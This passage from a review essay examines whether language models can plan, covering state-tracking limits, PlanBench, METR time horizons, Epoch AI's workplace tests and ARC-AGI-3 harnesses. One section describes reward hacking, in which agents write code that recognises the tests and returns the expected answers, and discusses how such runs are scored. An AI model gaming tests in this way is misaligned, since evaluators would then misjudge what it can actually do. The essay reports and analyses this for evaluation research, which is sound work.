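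Meyerson and colleagues also found that accuracy per move hardly changed as they added disks. This supports the view that models fail at the long version of the puzzle because of what builds up over many moves, not because individual moves get harder. *LEAD* (2026) includes a similar method that shows the model only the current state, and describes this as eliminating the errors that accumulate in the context.

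The million moves are much weaker evidence of the model's ability to plan or keep track of a situation. The researchers put the strategy in the prompt, although models often suggest the same one when asked. The harness stored the positions between calls, and voting removed mistakes. The combined system kept an accurate representation for a million steps, but the model only had to work out one move and its result in each call. A conventional program of a few lines could do the whole task.

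It is also unclear how many real tasks would suit this method. Someone has to divide the task into small steps, and the software has to recognise when two answers agree. Agreement is easy to check for disk positions but hard to check for, say, two drafts of a contract. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a strategy from having the insight to find one, and their main experiment tests only execution.

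### A ceiling on state tracking

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that models need this kind of outside help because their architecture limits how long they can track a situation exactly. In their main test, a model gets a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to find a series of swaps between neighbours that produces a target row. They tested twelve models and estimated how many swaps a puzzle had to require for accuracy to fall to 50%. Without tools, the estimates ranged from 19 to 31. On puzzles that required more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by reasoning in writing and 76–94% when they could use an exact solver.

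Guo and colleagues explain the decline by an error rate that rises during the task. For GPT-4o, they estimate the chance of an error at step d as

0.02 + 0.001d

If the error rate stayed at 2% per step, a model would have a 50% chance of completing about 35 steps without an error. Because the rate increases, the chance falls to 50% at 22 steps. One proposed cause of the increase is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. As the text grows, attention spreads over more of it, and the model may read its latest state less clearly.

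Guo and colleagues tried several ways to raise the limit without tools. Encouraging longer reasoning improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and telling the model how many swaps it needed improved it by about six. Fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions added only 0.9 points. They take these results as evidence that the model's architecture sets the limit and that further training could not remove it.

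That conclusion is too strong. They fine-tuned only one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that larger models and datasets are needed to separate limits of capacity from limits of data. Their theorem about attention doesn't imply a ceiling at 31 steps either. They estimate that GPT-4o's attention could distinguish about 2^18,425 states, far more than the roughly 2^44 possible arrangements of 16 items. Their measurements of how attention spreads account for about 11% of the rise in errors, and they did not measure the proposed cause of the rest.

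The 50% point also varies with the model. It rose from 20 swaps for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 28 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The highest value was 31, for o3-mini, which outperformed the larger o3, probably because of its way of reasoning, Guo and colleagues think. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models might have handled more swaps at higher effort. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes out each new arrangement can, in theory, follow a series of swaps of any length.

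Another problem with the tool comparison is that the solver takes over two tasks from the model, finding the right swaps and keeping track of them. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show how much of the failure comes from losing track.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests tracking more directly, using a system in which a language model reads each event and a separate register holds the state. The system gave the exact final state for 1,151 of 1,152 items in two formats it had trained on, though a smaller version got none right in a format it had not seen. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same items did as well or better in 19 of 24 comparisons on two kinds of problem, while the register system did better in 5 of 6 on another kind. The two systems used different base models, so the comparison is rough,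 but it suggests that training can help more than Guo and colleagues' experiment implies. The paper also warns that when an output limit cuts off a model's reply, the missing answer can look like a failure to track the state.

The figure of 19 to 31 steps is therefore better understood as a measurement of particular models on particular tasks. Guo and colleagues advise that an agent should use a reliable solver for any part of a task that has one. This advice doesn't depend on the ceiling, and in their tests following it helped at every length.

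### Steps that look good now

An agent can keep perfect track of a situation and still choose a bad step. During a house move, packing the screwdriver on Thursday looks like progress because it leaves one less thing to pack. The mistake becomes clear only on Saturday, when the screwdriver is needed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning leads language models into this kind of mistake. They describe a reasoning agent as one that gives each action a score û(s, a) based on how good it looks in the current state s, then takes the highest-scoring action.

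They prove by construction that such an agent can fail badly. If it scores action a above action b in some state, an environment can be built in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of any size. The agent takes a and gets nothing. Keeping several partial plans, a method called beam search, doesn't guarantee a better result, because the agent may drop the best plan before its reward appears. In some environments where every agent of this kind fails, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan.

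To test the argument, Wang and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer questions by following links in a database of facts. Accuracy fell quickly as the questions required more links. The researchers also identified traps, links that looked good at first but led away from the answer, and the model often chose one at the first step. Agents with and without lookahead did equally well when forced to make a correct first choice, and all of them failed when forced into a trap.

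FLARE, a proposed remedy, simulates what could follow each possible action and uses the results to choose its next action. It takes only that action before planning again, much as MuZero does. With FLARE, the small Llama model often did better than GPT-4o did with step-by-step reasoning.

This is good evidence for lookahead, but whether it shows a failure of reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning. The proof fixes the scores first and then constructs an environment where they fail. An agent that changes its scores after reading the environment's rules may avoid this failure. Scores can also take the distant future into account, as Q-learning trains an agent to do. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied chooses one move at a time, but its choice depends on a move two turns later.

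A reasoning model can also write down the likely consequences of an action and, if they are bad, consider another before acting. This is a form of lookahead, even though the model generates it one token at a time. So the argument applies best to agents that commit to each action because of its immediate appeal. The small Llama model behaved this way, but the experiments don't show that the best current models do.

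### PlanBench, then and now

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the benchmark most closely associated with the claim that language models can't plan. Its tasks include block-stacking problems and a "mystery" version with the same logic but unrelated names for the actions, so "pick up" might become "attack". In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary block problems and fewer than 5% of the mystery ones. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% and 53%, respectively.

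La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report newer scores. They tested models alone and in a system where the model translates the problem into a formal language and a conventional planner solves it:

| PlanBench task | Gemini 3 Flash alone | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depots | 99% | 21% | 90% |
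| Logistics | 97% | 49% | 100% |
| Mystery blocks | 97% | 33% | 100% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 98% | 7% | 100% |

GPT-5.4's results without the planner are surprisingly low, given that the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged 77% alone. The difference may be due more to how much reasoning each model wrote than to its ability. GPT-5 mini also judged the answers, so the scores are approximate. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash has nearly solved these tasks without help.

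PlanBench was never very demanding, because its blocks problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 much harder tasks based on an international competition for planning programs. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their plans. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and tested the models again:

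| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task and used far less computing power, but the models no longer failed after a few dozen steps. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) notes that frontier models have solved blocks problems with up to 477 blocks.

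Such long plans don't necessarily involve much search. In the blocks problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal. A model using this rule mainly has to carry it out without losing track, which earlier models struggled to do. The models' success also varied widely by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain, but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

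Gemini may also have benefited from seeing similar problems in training. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight kinds of task even with random names. But on the four it didn't recognise, it solved 134 tasks, only seven fewer than before the names were randomised, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

Deliberately confusing names can still reduce planning performance. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports large performance drops in several reasoning models, especially on blocks problems. On one set of renamed tasks, o4-mini succeeded 60% of the time. When the researchers asked it to translate the names back into meaningful ones, its success rate rose to 98%.

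## How long a task AI systems can finish

Nobody can count the steps in a week of programming the way they can count the moves in a blocks problem. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. The best public models now have horizons of about a working week on software tasks. Whether this is good evidence that they can plan depends on what the time horizon measures and how agents get through long tasks.

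### From stopwatch to curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, the procedure has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
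2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people had. Software scores the result.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means that the log odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

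Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly the chance of success declines.

If an agent's 50% horizon is 8 hours and β is 0.6, halving the task length to 4 hours raises its log odds of success from 0 to 0.6, which is a 65% chance. An 80% chance means log odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Reaching that takes 1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings, so the agent's 80% horizon is 8 / 2^2.3, or about 1.6 hours. By the same calculation, its 99% horizon would be under three minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would be very sensitive to a few broken ones.

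An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The eight hours are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code.

A model may always solve some tasks near its 50% time horizon and never solve others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original task set. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

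### From minutes to a working week

METR started measuring task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing single ones, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post accompanying its paper. The resulting graph became famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

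In the original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and found faster growth. The horizon doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. These are some of the estimates from the larger set. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

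| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2–7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

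The new tasks also changed the estimates for older models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, so a model's estimated horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it.

The intervals widen because few tasks remained that the models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

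METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models. It adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It attributes the week-long estimate to The Information. These figures fit the earlier data reasonably well, since doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would bring the horizon to 40 hours in August. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year.

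The trend is better established than any single estimate. "About a working week" is approximate, and the range for Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain estimates of this size can be.

The update also covers work that needs judgment, where models remain weaker. METR had models design AI evaluations. It also had them score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Neither kind of work gives quick feedback the way running a program's tests does. Researchers may not discover that an evaluation is badly designed until they have run it on several models and tried to interpret the results.

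Models are getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models are what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. The same article says METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

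### Uncertain human times

METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Human timings were less common for long tasks, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28–47%.

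An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but one that grows with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the graph would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Timing people is also expensive, and each new benchmark needs its own study. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from model performance, using a scale calibrated on tasks that people have already done. This would help compare benchmarks, but it is less suited to measuring whether AI systems are catching up with people on new kinds of work, because it assumes that tasks that are harder for models still take people longer.

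Equal steps on METR's graph may not represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A tenfold rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

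Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the graph looked almost identical to METR's. So measuring ability in human time did not create the steady rise, even if that unit is misleading in places. But they see no reason to assume that the pattern will continue for longer tasks. If difficulty levelled off between one day and one week, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the jump to week-long tasks would be less impressive than it looks.

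### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR acknowledges that this makes them "cleaner" than most paid work. It expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. It also found that AI systems score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

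In some fields, the time a person needs may not be a useful measure. When METR tried it on questions about videos, it was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. Progress may also be fastest in the fields METR focuses on, because developers have targeted programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in those two fields.

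*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest reported gap between tests and real work, using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. His projection for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, implying an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

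Naam projected the horizons in these comparisons from a general index of AI capability rather than using METR's own measurements, so part of the gap may come from the projection. Part may also come from the 80% threshold, because employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or describe them too badly for anyone to do them. If a fifth of all requests were like this, no system could exceed 80% at any length, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Such problems seem unlikely to account for a factor of 33 on their own, though, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

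### Models that exploit the test

Agents can also exploit automatic scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass certain tests may write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. METR searches for reward hacking with keywords and language models, has people check the suspicious runs, and changes scores where necessary. When METR enlarged its task set, it also fixed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit.

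Runs in which an agent takes a shortcut instead of doing the task are hard to score. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved the task properly had it not found the shortcut first. Excluding them avoids this choice, but the remaining runs are no longer a representative sample.

Take the agent with the 8-hour horizon again, and suppose that half of its successes were exploits at that length, with the same effect on its log odds at other lengths:

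| Treatment of exploits | Success rate on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as successes | 50% | 8 hours |
| Leave out | 33% | 3.6 hours |
| Count as failures | 25% | 2.2 hours |

METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Better tasks would reduce this problem, but longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to find a flaw in the scoring.

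### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI has tried to avoid some of these difficulties by testing models on work its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judging the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in Epoch's November 2026 test met that standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the strongest models on Epoch's general index of capability.

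In an October round with slightly older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying an average of 65% of the requirements on Epoch's checklists (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart crammed with too much information. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

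While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. It had the feedback it needed, but didn't connect the missing answers to the limit it had set earlier.

These tests cover only one organisation and a few kinds of work. A model that completes 65% of a checklist hasn't necessarily done 65% of the job, because the missing items may be the hardest. Epoch's results also have a selection effect. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of Epoch's work.

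### Does a week-long task require a plan?

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This suggests an argument that agents with long horizons must plan:

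1. A week-long task has many steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.
2. Some early choices look fine at the time but ruin the work that follows.
3. An agent that never worked out consequences in advance would often make such choices, and so would rarely finish.
4. The best agents finish about half of these tasks.
5. Therefore they work out consequences in advance, which is planning.

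The third premise is the weak one. Suppose an agent has to translate a large program into another programming language, and the program comes with 400 tests. The agent translates one file, runs the tests, reads the first error message and fixes whatever caused it. It repeats this until all the tests pass. It can use the error messages to decide what to do next and the number of failed tests to judge its progress, so it may never need to represent the finished program or compare different ways of producing it.

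Bad early choices do less damage in this kind of work than in physical work because they are easier to reverse. An agent can restore yesterday's version of a file in a second. METR's measure includes such repairs, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) calls "the agent's own recovery during a run", so an agent that finishes after many mistakes gets the same score as one that makes none.

The time a person needs for a task does not measure how many steps an agent needs. Agents often write in one go what a person would write and revise in stages, and they look up fewer things. If a person needs two days to learn a file format that the model learned in training, those two days add no decisions that the agent has to get right.

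The horizon curve can't show whether agents plan. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes it as a convenient shape, not an account of how models solve problems. On the paper's set of maths problems, a curve based on exponential decay ranked the models in much the same way. Compounding errors would also produce exponential decay if agents made mistakes at a constant rate and didn't correct them. On METR's original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, close to the 18 minutes or so that a constant error rate would predict.

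Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. Agents therefore seem to fail more because of something about particular tasks than because of slips that could happen anywhere. The cause could be a lack of useful feedback or a need for foresight.

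The weak results on judgment tasks fit the feedback explanation, since in these tasks an agent can't quickly find out that it has gone wrong. They don't prove it, because models may simply have had less useful training for such tasks. Reinforcement learning also works best where software can check the answer.

An agent that works by correcting its mistakes also needs internal representations. To learn from a failed test, it needs some idea of what should have happened and which of its own actions could have caused the difference. GPT-6 Astra lacked this when it mistook its own low output limit for a weakness in the models it was testing. Feedback also has to add new information. Experiments reviewed in *The Ineliminable Anchor* found that simply asking a model to reconsider can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

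Agents probably combine some planning with a lot of correction, and the proportions may vary from task to task. GPT-5 can plan without correction, since it wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps with no tools for trying them out. A horizon of a week shows that combining planning and correction works on software, but not how much of the success comes from planning.

Researchers could change the conditions of the same tasks to test how much an agent relies on correcting its mistakes. They could withhold test results until the end, make some actions irreversible, or add an early choice, such as how to store the data, whose drawbacks appear only days later. These changes should greatly lower the success rate of an agent that relies on correction, and lower it less for one that works out consequences in advance. People would need to do the altered tasks too, because they would also slow down without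 feedback. Researchers could then measure how much more the agent's success rate fell than theirs.

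## Whether AI systems can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment

A programming agent that starts a week-long task can already roughly predict what its actions will do, because its training text covers programming languages, tools and error messages. To find out whether a system can build a world model instead of recalling one, researchers have to test it in an environment with unfamiliar rules. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that does this with 135 small video games. The games have no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules.

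### Playing without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

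ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game with the code name cd82. The screen shows a container like a bucket and, at the top left, a pattern. The game calls on each of the four abilities that the benchmark tests:

1. Exploration: the player tries the keys and finds that one turns the container and another dips it in paint.
2. Modelling: the player works out how these effects combine. The way the container faces determines which side gets the paint.
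3. Goal-setting: the player guesses that the pattern at the top left is there to be copied.
4. Planning and execution: the player works out which turns and dips will reproduce the pattern, carries them out, and changes the plan if something unexpected happens.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. For each level, it is

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it gets 25%. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1%, though in practice the test stops an agent that has used five times the baseline. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus.

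Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. A low score can therefore come from an agent that understood the game but learned it slowly.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. The agent can reason between moves for as long as its harness allows, so the score measures how much experience of a game an agent needs, not how much computation.

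To set the baseline, the foundation tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, which makes it demanding on hard levels because it leaves out everyone who gave up. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

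### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for its annual contest. The official scores come from the semi-private set because the public games are easier and developers can practise on them.

Most of these semi-private scores come from ARC Prize's pages, including *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and makes them rely on visible notes. The provider adapter, which ARC Prize introduced later, uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening the history.

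| Model | Score published (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October–December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November–December | 81.2% | Probably 97.7% |

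The last figure is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. The scores it lists for the three models above Fable 5.2 match those models' adapter scores, so the last figure is probably an adapter score too.

News reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large rise for models released two months apart.

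With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even where AI systems could finish the games. It now observes that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

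### Where earlier models went wrong

In May 2026, when the best models still scored under 1%, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out what it was for. By its fourth step in cd82, Opus 4.7 knew that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected these facts with the pattern at the top left, and scored 0%.

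Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 explained the game cd82 in terms of falling sand and treated another game, about combinations of keys, as Breakout. The models then used their actions to test rules that belonged to the familiar games.

Models sometimes won a level without working out its rules. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite that mistake. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 assumed that it had to click on each target to fill it, and never recovered from the error.

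According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but didn't stick to it. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Moving between ideas like this looks like a weakness in reasoning, but the harness may have contributed by making the model forget why it had preferred one idea to another.

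### What the harness made the model forget

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens.

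OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two changes. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. In one game, the model solved all six levels, whereas no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI explains that the model no longer had to interpret the game again every turn, so it thought less before each action and followed more consistent strategies. The same model played the same games in both conditions, so earlier exposure to the public games is unlikely to explain the rise. But the headline comparison changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

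ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra varied how much the model reasoned. These are the semi-private scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference under the standard harness, though there the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, with private reasoning turned off, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness can carry forward.

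The bottom row also suggests that preserving private reasoning isn't the whole explanation for the adapter's advantage. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of that gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

### Writing the rules as a program

Other harnesses also tell the model how to investigate the game. One called Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against past observations and plan inside it. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes a system that uses the same basic loop:

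1. The agent makes some moves, and the system records what it observes.
2. The model writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do.
3. A verifier runs the recorded actions through the program and compares its predictions with what happened. If they differ, the model revises the program.
4. The model rewrites the program in a simpler form.
5. The agent uses the program to look for a series of actions that should reach the goal.
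6. The system carries out the plan. If the game does something the program didn't predict, the agent has a new observation to explain.

The program is a transition function of the kind a planner needs. If f is the program, s₁, s₂, … are the recorded states and a₁, a₂, … are the actions, the check is that

f(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁

for every recorded step t. Passing this check is not enough, because a program could simply store a list of everything that has happened so far. It would reproduce the past perfectly and predict nothing new.

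The system tries to simplify the program because a simpler program can also predict cases the agent has not seen. Suppose the agent has seen a key turn an object from north to east and from east to south. A program that only lists these two observations cannot predict what the key will do to an object that faces south. The rule "turn a quarter clockwise" covers both observations and predicts that the object will turn west. Rodionov treats simplification as a practical substitute for the principle of minimum description length, which favours the theory that gives the shortest combined description of the rules and the data.

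The loop would probably have helped Opus 4.7 with ka59. A program in which clicking teleports the character might have passed every check on the first level, where the mistake caused no visible problems. On the second level, the verifier would have reported a mismatch the first time a click did something else. The model would still have had to work out the right rule, but it would have had clear evidence that its old one was wrong.

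A fixed procedure like this uses extra tokens. A report from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes a harness called PRO-LONG, which keeps the full history in a log and lets the agent retrieve the relevant parts. PRO-LONG scored about the same as Schema and another specialised harness, WorldModeler, but used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand

GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a harness that required it. In a game called s5i5, where the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms, ARC Prize found that the model had invented a compact notation for its notes. In one note it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another it listed the coordinates of the button for each operation. In a different game, it recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the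 player was carrying nothing.

Together, such notes describe the current state, some of what the actions do, and a plan. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's unusually precise and dense. The harness may have contributed to this, since letting a model carry forward only its notes favors compact ones.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for the rules of combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what it observed. The model had arrived at much the same loop that Schema imposes, including the check against observations.

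Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, calls this result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works.

### Whether the ability belongs to the model or the harness

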